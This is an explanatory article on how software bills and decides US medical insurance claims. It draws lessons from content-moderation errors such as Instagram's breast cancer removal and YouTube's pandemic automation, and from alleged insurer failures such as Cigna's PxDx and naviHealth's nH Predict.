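# Automated medical billing and insurance claims decisions: how they fail, what content moderation shows, and the case for human review

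## How is a medical claim billed and decided, and where does software take part?

Medical billing is how hospitals, clinics and other health care providers collect payment for care. In the United States, a provider usually sends the patient's health insurer a claim, a request for payment that lists codes for the diagnosis and the service. The insurer then decides whether to pay and how much, which the industry calls adjudication.

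Providers use software to write up visits, choose codes and send claims, and insurers use it to check, price, approve, reduce and refuse them. Some of these programs are decades old and only check that a form is complete, while others read a doctor's notes and estimate whether the patient needs the treatment. Patients see very little of this, so it helps to follow one case through.

### One knee, one scan

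Dana, an invented patient, twists her right knee coming off a ladder. Her doctor suspects a tear in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage inside the joint, and orders an MRI scan. The rest of the process depends on the doctor's note. In many clinics, software called an "ambient scribe" now drafts this note by recording the conversation and summarizing it. Every large health system in a recent survey had adopted these scribes, according to HIT Consultant's (2026) summary of a report on administrative AI.

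A coder, or a coding program, translates the note into codes. The procedure is easy to code as 73721, an MRI of a leg joint without contrast dye. The diagnosis is harder because US outpatient coding rules do not let a coder record a suspected condition as a confirmed one, so "probable meniscal tear" becomes M25.561, pain in the right knee. The doctor's actual reason for ordering the scan remains only in the note. Insurers have no direct access to that record, and according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), they rely on summaries that non-clinical staff often prepare.

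The imaging center sends the claim electronically, and software first checks whether Dana was a member of the plan on the date of the scan, whether the center has already billed for the same scan, and whether the procedure fits the diagnosis. A claim that fails one of these checks can be sent back before anyone at the insurer has looked at it.

A claim that passes goes on to adjudication, where the insurer decides whether the plan covers the service and calculates who owes what. Suppose the center charges $1,200 but its contract with the insurer sets the price at $500. Dana still owes $200 of her annual deductible, and after that she pays 20% of the rest. She therefore owes $260, and the insurer pays the center the other $240. The insurer also sends Dana an "Explanation of Benefits", a letter that lists these amounts. If the insurer refuses the claim, Dana or her doctor can appeal, first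 to the insurer and then, under private coverage, to an independent outside reviewer.

### Review before, during and after care

The insurer may well have considered Dana's scan before it took place. Many plans require prior authorization for expensive services, meaning the insurer decides in advance whether to cover them. Suppose Dana's plan covers a knee MRI after six weeks of physical therapy, or at once if the knee locks. Her doctor's office files a request with the evidence, and the insurer approves it, refuses it or asks for more. After an approval, the center still has to submit a claim, and the insurer can still refuse payment on other grounds.

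KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an overview from a health policy research group, distinguishes prior authorization from concurrent review, done while the patient is receiving care, and retrospective review, done afterwards. The effect of a refusal depends on its timing. If the insurer refuses beforehand, Dana may never have the scan. If she later has surgery and spends a week in a rehabilitation facility, a refusal during her stay means she must leave early or start paying for the bed herself. A refusal after the scan leaves either her or the imaging center with the bill.

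There is a real case for prior authorization, though doctors tend to loathe it. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites a federal advisory commission's finding that, in some studies, prior authorization cut costs without harming quality, for instance by steering patients to cheaper treatments. The commission also found that it can delay or block necessary care. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (Bair, 2026) calls it "a policy instrument", which seems right because whoever decides which services need permission is making health policy.

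Insurers issue two types of denial. In a medical necessity denial, the insurer judges that the care is not clinically appropriate for the patient under the plan's terms, for example because Dana should try physical therapy first. An administrative denial has some other basis, such as a missing code, a late filing or a service that the plan excludes. The distinction matters legally because, according to KFF, almost all the state laws on AI in this area concern medical necessity decisions and do not necessarily cover administrative ones. The distinction is also less clear than it sounds, because if the center bills without an authorization number, the insurer can issue an administrative denial for a scan that Dana plainly needed.

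### Three kinds of software

People use "AI" for almost any program an insurer runs. Three quite different technologies sit under the word.

The oldest kind of software applies fixed rules that someone at the insurer or its vendor writes in advance, such as "if the procedure code is 73721 and there is no authorization number, refuse." The program reads the coded fields of a claim, or the ticked boxes of a request form, and outputs "pay," "refuse," or "send to a person." The same input always gives the same result, and anyone with access to the rule can see why. Fixed rules often approve or deny claims outright. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without reviewing each one for medical necessity. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI.

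A statistical model compares facts about the patient and the request with thousands of earlier files and estimates a probability, such as a 94% chance that Dana's scan meets the test of medical necessity. The insurer has to choose a threshold and decide what happens to requests above and below it. One insurer told state regulators that its vendor's model looks for patterns in authorizations that clinicians had already reviewed, and that the system approves a request once the probability passes a set level. A person decides the remaining requests, perhaps with the score in view. Because the model learned from past reviewers' decisions, it can repeat their mistakes.

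Language models read and produce text. Given Dana's chart, a model can find the sentence about her knee locking, summarize forty pages for a nurse, fill in the request form, or draft a denial letter or an appeal against it. Hospitals have adopted these models quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* bases the finding in its title on American Hospital Association survey data. Officially, these tools mostly support a decision that someone or something else makes. But a reviewer with many cases waiting may read only the summary. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, worry that such summaries give reviewers a preconceived idea of the "right" answer.

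In practice, insurers chain the three together. The vendor just mentioned also converts faxes into structured data and extracts clinical details from free text, and those details then feed both rule-based approvals and manual review. This makes it harder to tell whether the software recommends or decides. If the extraction step misses the line about Dana's knee locking, a sound rule will run on false information, and no component's own log will show a malfunction.

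NORC (2024), a research organization that presented its findings to insurance regulators, sorted health plans' tools by role: those that are only administrative, those that decide cases from fixed inputs, and those whose algorithms change as data comes in. This scheme is useful to regulators, but it can make "administrative" tools look more harmless than they are.

### Two ways to be wrong

A wrongful denial is a refusal of care or payment that the plan's rules required the insurer to cover. A wrongful approval is payment of a claim that those rules did not cover or that the provider billed incorrectly. Both definitions take the plan's rules as given, so a denial can be harsh and medically foolish but still correct. If Dana's knee locks and the insurer refuses the scan, the denial is wrongful. If her knee doesn't lock and she has had only two weeks of therapy, paying for the scan is a wrongful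 approval, even if it shows a tear.

Wrongful denials mostly harm patients, but they also harm providers, who go unpaid or spend hours on the phone. Carroll (2025), in a presentation for the National Council of Insurance Legislators, cited a KFF survey of people whose claims had been denied: 26% reported significant delays in treatment, 24% could not get the recommended care, 24% said their health declined, and 55% paid more than they had expected. These figures suggest how much harm a mistaken denial can do, but they include justified denials, and a survey can't show that a denial caused the decline in health.

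The cost of a wrongful approval lands first on whoever funds the plan, which may be an insurer, an employer or the taxpayer. Later it reaches everyone in the plan. HIT Consultant describes how AI scribes have pushed more visits into higher-paying codes, and warns that the extra spending threatens to raise premiums and patients' share of costs. (A higher code is not always a wrong one, since the scribe may have caught work that the doctor used to leave out.)

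Wrongful denials and overpayments also differ in who notices them. A patient whose claim is wrongly denied has good reason to complain. Overpayments rarely draw complaints, so insurers look for them with audits and fraud-detection software. In the short run, an insurer also saves money when it wrongly denies a claim and loses money when it overpays. That is a reason not to expect the two error rates to fall together, though it doesn't prove that insurers deny claims in bad faith.

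### Which rules apply

What an insurer may do with Dana's claim depends on what kind of coverage she has.

- Employer plans at private companies fall under ERISA, a federal law that requires "full and fair" review of claims and exempts self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself, from most state insurance law.
- Marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act, are subject both to state insurance law and to a federal minimum of appeal rights.
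- Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare benefits to older and disabled people in return for a fixed government payment per member, under federal rules.
- Traditional Medicare is the government's own insurance for the same people and pays providers directly; it has used prior authorization sparingly, though in 2026 it began a trial of AI-assisted review in six states.
- Medicaid covers people with low incomes, and states run it under federal rules, often through private managed care companies.

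Most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, as KFF notes, so state laws on AI in claims review may not help them. In these plans the employer can change the policy, though patients can learn very little about who wrote the rules from the logo on their insurance card. LaPointe (2026) reported in *Five major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* that Amazon, Google, Meta and other employers agreed in October 2026 to reform prior authorization in their own self-funded plans.

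### How many insurers use AI

The best figures come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state regulators set common standards. Sixteen states surveyed 93 large health insurers, and 78 (84%) said they were using AI or machine learning somewhere in their business. The widely cited figures of 37% for prior authorization and 44% for claims adjudication come from Mello and colleagues, who attribute them to the same survey. All of these figures come from a single wave, which NAIC (2025) ran online from November 2024 to January 2025 and published that May, so they are probably low by now.

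The specific percentages should be read with some caution because the regulators' own documents give different ones. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* contains the raw counts. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), the summary by the Pennsylvania commissioner who led the work, converts them to percentages.

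| | Prior authorization | Claims adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with AI already in production | 18 | 31 |
| The same, as a share of all 93 | 19% | 33% |
| Share in Humphreys | 29% | 62% |
| Share in Mello and colleagues | 37% | 44% |

Different denominators explain most of the gap. The commissioner's percentages match the counts divided by the number of answers that reported a tool in use or planned (18 of 62 and 31 of 50). The 37% is consistent with leaving out companies with future plans (18 of 49), but the same method gives 42% for adjudication, not 44%. The raw counts are also uncertain, because the same report elsewhere lists 29 companies with AI in production to review prior authorizations for approval in the individual market alone, which is hard to reconcile with 18 overall.

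Of the 76 companies that sell individual coverage, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to approve prior authorizations. Nine were doing so to deny them, and four of those nine already had it in production. Several insurers wrote that their vendors may automate only approvals. When asked what share of their AI algorithms ran without human intervention, 54 of 84 companies answered zero.

That is mildly reassuring, but the companies were reporting on themselves to their regulators. The question was also about algorithms rather than decisions, and a single algorithm can settle a million claims. The survey's definition of AI excludes fixed rules, so a company that used them to deny claims automatically could still truthfully answer zero. The survey also covered only individual, group and student policies, which leaves out Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the self-funded plans that cover most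 insured workers.

### Why insurers automate

Insurers process millions of claims a year, and Medicare Advantage plans alone received nearly 50 million prior authorization requests in 2023, according to a KFF count that Carroll cites. No insurer could have a doctor read every file from scratch without raising premiums beyond what anyone would pay.

Patients should find speed the most attractive argument for using software. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests between 2019 and 2023, so most of the waiting ends in approval. If software can approve clear cases in seconds, patients get care sooner and reviewers have more time for difficult ones. Undark (2026) contrasts this hope with the fear of more wrongful denials, which 61% of doctors in an American Medical Association survey shared. The survey measured doctors' expectations, so it doesn't show whether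 insurers' software has increased wrongful denials.

Tahir and Norman report in *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* that in 2026 executives from nearly every major health insurer told Wall Street analysts that using AI in coverage decisions would save money. The savings could come from employing fewer clerks or from paying for less care, which would affect Dana very differently. Cheaper review also makes it worthwhile for insurers to review more. Mello and colleagues fear that AI could "supercharge a flawed process" in this way.

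Finally, human reviewers make frequent errors, as do the older algorithms. Two nurses can read the same chart and disagree about whether six weeks of stretching at home counts as physical therapy. A fixed rule or a stable predictive model will at least treat identical files identically, an advantage that critics of automation sometimes overlook. But if the rule or model is wrong, it will make the same mistake on every similar file, while a tired reviewer might make it only once.

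It is unclear how much of the promised saving has arrived. Healthcare Economist (2026) reports that AI mostly handles the simplest and cheapest prior authorizations, while people still decide the complex ones, and that the price of the AI may offset some or all of the savings. The cost per request is falling, but the number of exchanges is rising because insurers and providers both have software that can generate them. One provider complained: "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing."

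## What do errors in automated content moderation teach about claims?

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts an online platform removes, restricts or leaves alone. No staff could read every post, so platforms automated the work, much as insurers did with claims. Platforms' mistakes are easier to study than insurers' because users complain in public and, as the European Commission explains, EU law requires platforms to report how often their automated systems are wrong. A deleted photo matters less than a refused knee scan, but the software behind the two decisions can fail in similar ways.

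### From score to removal

When someone uploads a photo, software may first compare it with a database of known illegal images, which catches only copies of those images. For new material, platforms use a classifier, a statistical model that estimates how likely a post is to break a given rule. It might score the photo 0.97 for nudity. The platform could remove everything above 0.95, send anything between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human moderator, and leave the rest up. After a removal, the user gets a notice and can often appeal, either to a person or to more software.

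Lowering the threshold for removing posts catches more that break the rules but also takes down more that don't. Insurers face the same trade-off, but in at least some of their systems a high score leads to an approval and everything else goes to a person, so the typical mistake is a wrongful approval. Moderation is a closer guide to the fixed rules and models that refuse claims outright or make a reviewer more likely to refuse them.

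Platforms also leave the harder judgments to people. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) studied a social network that publishes its moderation log. The median "porn" label appeared 7.1 seconds after the post, while the median "rude" label took 8.4 days. The researchers treat a long delay as a sign of human involvement, which is reasonable, although a backlog would cause the same delay.

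### A missed exception

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink image on Instagram about the signs of breast cancer, as part of the annual "Pink October" campaign. Five of its eight photographs showed uncovered nipples. A nudity classifier removed the post without any human involvement, although the rules of Instagram's owner, Facebook (now Meta), expressly allowed uncovered nipples for breast cancer awareness. The software had failed to recognize the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" on the image.

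The user appealed to Facebook without success, and then to the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's moderation decisions. According to the Board's *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA*, Facebook noticed its mistake only when the Board took up the case. It restored the post in early December, after the campaign had ended. Facebook then asked the Board to drop the matter, and argued that it made no difference whether software or a person had removed the post. The Board disagreed, writing that when removal is fully automatic, the policies are "essentially embedded into code".

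The same is true of insurance. Dana's plan covers a knee MRI immediately if her knee locks, but her claim lists only the code for knee pain. A program that reads only codes can't apply the exception, however clearly the plan states it.

Meta sensibly improved its detection of text on images in July 2021. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) reports that in one 30-day period in 2023, this helped send 2,500 more posts to human review that the system would previously have removed. The software only had to recognize that those posts might fall under the exception, not decide whether they did. Today's language models would have little trouble with a Portuguese caption or a line about a locking knee, if someone gives them the page it is on.

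### A proxy in place of the rule

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, Mark, took photos of his toddler's swollen genitals to keep track of the problem. A nurse at their health care provider asked for photos for the doctor to look at before a video appointment. Mark's phone had backed up his pictures to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them as possible child sexual abuse. Two days later Google disabled his account. Mark lost his email, photos and phone number, and the police obtained a warrant for everything in the account. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) also describes a Houston father, Cassio, who had photographed his son at a pediatrician's request. The police cleared both men, but Google did not restore either account.

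The law forbids the sexual exploitation of children. Software can't detect exploitation directly, so it looks for a proxy, something that usually accompanies exploitation, such as an explicit image of a child. The proxy fails when someone takes such an image for a different reason.

Under Google's procedure, a human moderator would also have checked the photos before the company reported Mark. Google later said that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness, and that they had found another video it considered problematic, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it sounded like an ordinary family morning. However closely the reviewers looked at the photos, they could not see why a father had taken them. Mark had explained in his appeal that he took them because of his son's infection.

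EFF, a digital civil liberties group, collected other cases in which a match didn't mean the user had committed an offense. LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to EU authorities in the second half of 2021 over files that matched known abuse images, and manual review confirmed only 31 of them. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how an app developer uploaded a widely used research dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. The images were illegal, but Google was wrong to treat him as an offender. It suspended his accounts, and he couldn't get back in for months, even though he had reported the dataset himself.

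An insurer deciding whether Dana still needs her bed in the rehabilitation facility has a similar difficulty. It can't measure need directly, but software can estimate how long patients like her usually stay. That estimate is decent evidence, but the insurer is misusing it as a proxy for need when it stops paying on day 14 because the average patient went home then, regardless of what Dana's therapist has written.

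### A wider net

YouTube normally lets software flag videos and people judge them. Its reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. The pandemic sent many of those reviewers home in the spring of 2020. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says the company chose to let the software remove videos by itself and accept more mistakes, rather than remove only what the remaining staff had time to check. In child safety and violent extremism, where it accepted the lowest accuracy, removals more than tripled.

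The totals below combine YouTube's percentages with counts from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The appeal rates and the numbers of reinstated videos are calculated from these figures.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
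| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated (approximate) | 41,500 | 162,500 |

Removals doubled and reinstatements roughly quadrupled, yet the appeal rate hardly moved, so anyone watching only that rate would have missed the change. One innocent explanation is that YouTube mostly withheld "strikes", its formal penalties, when no human had reviewed a removal, so creators had less reason to appeal. Another is that many videos had no audience to lose. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020) reports that 44% of those removed had never been viewed. The 50% success rate for appeals doesn't mean that half of all removals were wrong, because people choose which removals to contest.

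By September, the same article reports, YouTube was planning to bring back more human review.

An insurer with too few nurses to review claims has to make a similar choice. It can pay the doubtful claims, hold them until a nurse is free, or refuse them and wait to see who appeals. Refusing is cheapest if few people appeal. YouTube at least announced what it was doing, but a patient has no obvious way to find out that her insurer has changed its threshold for refusing claims.

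### One mistake, many copies

A software fault can cause many wrong moderation decisions at once, while a careless moderator makes them one at a time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives, posts wrongly treated as violations, during "a very brief period" in late 2025. According to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, more than 500 people told the broadcaster in the summer of 2025 that they had lost Instagram or Facebook accounts. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. These people weren't a representative sample, so we can't calculate an error rate from their reports, but so many similar accusations could well have a common cause.

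In the fall of 2026, Meta's systems restricted the No Kings protest coalition, a Florida Senate candidate and the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula. Meta blamed system errors each time (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*). All of these users could get a journalist to call Meta, which most people can't do.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether errors share a cause or are a coincidence. Google flagged Mark and Cassio within a day of each other, and EFF suggests that the timing might point to a flaw in the software or the human review at that moment, or might mean nothing.

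One advantage of automation is that a company can correct a repeated mistake everywhere at once. Facebook had promised to apply the Board's decisions to "identical content with parallel context". Similarly, if one appeal shows that a rule omits the exception for locking knees, an insurer could find every knee MRI refused under that rule and decide those cases again. If it pays only Dana's claim, the same rule will still apply to the next patient.

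### "Doesn't follow our rules"

In September 2026 Meta closed the accounts of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman who had been on Facebook for 20 years. The only explanation for the Facebook ban was that her account "doesn't follow our rules". She appealed, and within minutes Meta told her the case was closed and she could not appeal again. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports, adds that she could reach only chatbots. Meta may have had a good reason for the ban, but Ault can't contest it without knowing what it is.

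A notice that names a rule can be almost as useless as one that doesn't. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, describes how Meta accused Camille Hanson and her husband, who taught English online to nearly a million followers, of breaking its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson had no idea what she had done, and a week after she appealed, Meta permanently rejected the appeal. In the breast cancer case, the notice cited Instagram's short guidelines, which seemed to ban such images altogether, and left out the Facebook standard that allowed them, so a user who trusted the notice would have given up.

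In that decision, the Board recommended that Facebook always name the specific rule, and tell users when software has made the decision. More than five years later, the Board still had "due process concerns" about how Meta bans accounts, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026).

For Dana, the equivalent is a letter that says only that the scan was "not medically necessary." If the letter said that the plan requires six weeks of physical therapy or a record of the knee locking, her doctor could send the relevant line of the chart that afternoon. Without that, the doctor has to guess what is missing or send all forty pages of the chart.

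### What platforms report about their errors

Large platforms in the EU had to publish error figures for the second half of 2025 using a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects these figures for the eight largest social networks. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software caught.

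| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

The platforms reported these figures themselves, and the figures seem inconsistent with other information they reported. X marked almost all its decisions as not automated, although it made them nearly instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but labeled no individual decision as fully automated.

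The platforms don't seem to mean the same thing by recall either. TikTok's recall of 93.8% equals the share of violating content that, according to Social Media Today, its software handled without human review. If the two are the same statistic, it leaves out every violation that nobody found. A few months earlier, TikTok (2025) had advertised an accuracy of 99.2%. The new template probably measures something different, since the software is unlikely to have become much worse by the end of the year.

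Meta also publishes a worldwide estimate of precision. *Precision* (2025) explains that Meta's reviewers re-review a sample of everything the company has removed, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. This is much better than counting successful appeals, because it includes people who never appealed. The Board had recommended continuous audits of this kind in the breast cancer case. An insurer could run the same kind of audit on its denials.

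In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) correctly reports both that about one removal in ten was a mistake and that fewer than one in a thousand of all posts were removed by mistake. An insurer could likewise report its wrongful denials as a share of denials or as a share of all claims, and the second will always look better. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. The EU figures in the table are higher, but they cover a different region and perhaps different decisions.

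Outside checks are rarer and show worse results. Singh and colleagues reviewed 1,000 labeled Bluesky posts and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. In another 1,000 posts chosen at random, they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as Bluesky had, which gives a recall of 22%. The recall figure is rough because it relies on their own judgment and a random sample of 1,000 posts probably contains few harmful ones.

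Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users in the EU contested, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Courthouse News reports that one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, found that platforms had left up hateful posts as well as deleted legitimate ones.

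In response to critics, a Meta spokesman said that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five of the accounts the New York Times asked about. These claims may well be right, and the rise in Instagram's precision is consistent with them. Better software would have helped the Brazilian user, but Ault still would not have been told which rule she had broken.

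### Why a high accuracy can mislead

In the table, YouTube's software has an accuracy of 98.9% even though it caught almost nothing, because most videos follow the rules. If the three figures describe the same set of videos, only about 1.1% of them broke the rules, and a program that never flagged anything would also have scored 98.9%.

The opposite problem is software that flags too much. If 1% of a million posts break the rules and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both good and bad posts, it correctly flags 9,500 of the 10,000 bad posts and wrongly flags 49,500 of the 990,000 good ones. Only 16% of its 59,000 flags are right. The share of cases that really are bad is called the base rate, and when it is low, false flags outnumber correct ones. EFF made this argument against an EU plan to scan private messages, saying that software whose accuracy was "significantly above 90%"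 would flag millions of innocent messages among billions.

Now suppose that the classifier reads claims and that 10% of them are not payable.

| | Posts | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Base rate | 1% | 10% |
| Correct flags | 9,500 | 95,000 |
| False flags | 49,500 | 45,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 68% |

The same software's flags are far more likely to be right on claims, which is a point in insurers' favor. But it wrongly flags almost as many people, and anyone with a valid claim still runs a 5% risk of a false flag. The 10% base rate is also only an assumption. For a routine service that is almost always payable, the rate could be close to that of moderation, and most flags would again be wrong.

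Platforms achieve a precision of around 90% even though few posts break the rules. To do that, their systems must wrongly flag far fewer than 5% of good posts, and one way is to remove only posts that score as very likely violations. The drawback is lower recall, and Facebook, by its own account, missed nearly half of the violations. An insurer could protect patients in the same way by refusing only the clearest cases, if it were willing to pay more claims that it should have refused.

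### How far the comparison holds

Direct comparisons between content moderation and insurance claims are hard to find. The Oversight Board, YouTube and EFF all discuss automated mistakes without mentioning insurance. The parallels above are therefore inferences, some weaker than others.

Instagram doesn't owe anybody a place for a photo. In the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the EU enforced the platforms' own terms. Dana, or her employer, has paid for coverage, and a contract says what the plan must cover. This makes an insurer's mistake more serious, and often easier to prove. Two sensible people can disagree forever about whether a post is rude, but her chart either mentions a locking knee or it doesn't. (Plenty of medical necessity disputes are closer to the argument about rudeness, especially over how much rehabilitation is enough.)

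The chart also records why somebody did something, information that Google's reviewers lacked, and insurers employ nurses and doctors who can understand it. Claims review should therefore lose less context than moderation does. That advantage depends on a clinician opening the chart, since medical training is of little use to someone who sees only a code and a score.

Volume is a weaker excuse for skipping human review at insurers than at platforms. The eight platforms in the table recorded 630 million moderation decisions in the EU's public database in six months, too many for anyone to review carefully. Medicare Advantage plans approve more than 93% of prior authorization requests, which leaves fewer than 3.5 million refusals a year. Having a clinician read every refusal would be expensive but possible.

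Insurers have less financial incentive to correct wrongful refusals than platforms have to correct wrongful removals. A platform that wrongly removes a video loses potential advertising revenue, even if it also avoids trouble with regulators. YouTube had little to gain from continuing as before when half of the appeals against its removals began to succeed. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money unless someone appeals. An error that saves money can persist for a long time without anyone intending it, because nobody inside the company has a pressing reason to look for it.

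Reinstatement was a poor remedy even in moderation, as the Brazilian user found when the post came back two months late. In health care, how much a successful appeal can fix depends on whether the patient has already had the care. If Dana has had her scan and only the bill is in dispute, winning the appeal can undo most of the harm, much as a platform can restore a video. If the insurer refused her rehabilitation and reverses the decision three weeks after she went home, she has still missed three weeks of therapy. YouTube could remove videos broadly and rely on appeals to correct the mistakes, but an insurer that did the same with care that hasn't happened yet would be relying on a remedy that often comes too late.

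## How do insurers' automated decisions go wrong?

Unlike large platforms in the EU, US insurers have published very little about how often their software is wrong, so most of the evidence comes from lawsuits, journalists and one Senate investigation. Much of this evidence consists of allegations, and the companies dispute a good deal of it. Language models are an exception because researchers can test them without an insurer's permission.

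### Fixed rules: Cigna's PxDx

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has used a claim review process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). Several patients sued after ProPublica, a news organization, exposed the process in 2023. According to the patients, software compares the codes on each claim with Cigna's list of the diagnoses that justify each procedure. Cigna pays the claims that match and groups the rest into batches, and a company doctor signs off on the denials without opening any patient's medical records.

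The patients allege that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Nobody can read a chart in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors were signing off on the list's results without reviewing the claims. The average is a little less damning if they worked in batches, because a doctor who spends a minute on 50 claims with the same mismatched codes also averages 1.2 seconds per claim, though those 50 patients may have little else in common.

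In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and rejected most of the patients' account. It said that it had used the process to speed up payment for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments", and to decide whether certain services were medically necessary. It admitted that it had denied some drug tests for two of the patients after a PxDx review, but said it had not used PxDx on one patient's CT scan. (A federal judge has dismissed some of the claims and let others continue.)

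Any fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense. Cigna presumably means that PxDx isn't artificial intelligence, which is probably right. Its admission about medical necessity matters more, because medical necessity depends on the individual patient, and a pair of codes barely describes that patient.

Such a list has a sensible use. The drug tests that Cigna denied were billed under codes for testing for 15 or more types of drug at once, and an insurer can reasonably expect a diagnosis that explains why a patient needed such a broad test. The list also lets Cigna pay matching claims immediately, without having a doctor study thousands of files for cheap tests.

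Software can flag a valid claim because the insurer's list doesn't pair its diagnosis code with its procedure code. Suppose Dana's insurer lists a torn meniscus, but not knee pain, as grounds for a knee MRI. Her coder had to record the suspected tear as knee pain, so the software flags a mismatch. The doctor, the coder and the imaging center all did their jobs properly. The fault is in the list, which may have been too short from the start or may not have been updated when medical guidelines changed.

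These errors are at least easy to find. An insurer can sort its denials by pairs of codes and have a doctor read a few dozen charts for each common pair. If most of those patients needed the test, the pair belongs on the list.

### Prediction: nH Predict

After a stroke or a broken hip, many patients leave the hospital for a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides short-term rehabilitation. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages this care for the group's own insurer, UnitedHealthcare, and several others. Its software, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will stay.

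KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes a tool that searches millions of medical records for people similar to a new patient in age, diagnoses and existing conditions. It bases its forecast for the new patient on what happened to them. The database covers 6 million patients, according to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth that The Hospitalist summarizes, and the tool also uses information about the patient's living situation.

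Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, was forecast to need 16.6 days of care. The health news outlet STAT reported her case in an article on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying because it had concluded that she was ready to return to the apartment where she lived alone. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes a naviHealth document with the same figure, probably for the same person, that bases the forecast on "similar patients". But Walter was allergic to pain medicine, an allergy that could slow anyone's therapy, and there can't be many 85-year-olds with both that injury and that allergy to compare her with.

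The average stay of similar patients is useful for planning but makes a poor limit on coverage. Suppose the tool finds ten people like Dana, who stayed in the facility for 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 18, 26 and 38 days. Their average stay is 16.6 days, but seven of them left sooner. A 17-day limit would have saved the insurer nothing on those seven and cut a total of 31 days of paid care from the other three, who were slowest to heal. A more detailed model would narrow the spread by finding closer matches, but people with the same age and diagnosis still recover at different speeds. The tool could also report a range, such as 9 to 38 days, which nobody would mistake for a deadline.

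In the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, STAT's reporters say that naviHealth's managers expected employees to follow the forecast closely. The company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, or about four hours for a forecast of 16.6 days. Employees who didn't follow the projections almost exactly risked losing their jobs.

An overall target needn't apply to each patient. The ten imaginary patients stayed a total of 166 days, exactly as projected, so staff could have met the target without sending anybody home early. The target starts to do harm if the forecasts run low, or if managers hold individual employees to it. One employee has too few patients for the long and short stays to cancel out. An employee who happens to have two slow healers in a month will be well over the target, and the quickest way to get back to it is to end somebody's stay.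 The forecast then works as a rule, even if it is only a guide under the company's written policy.

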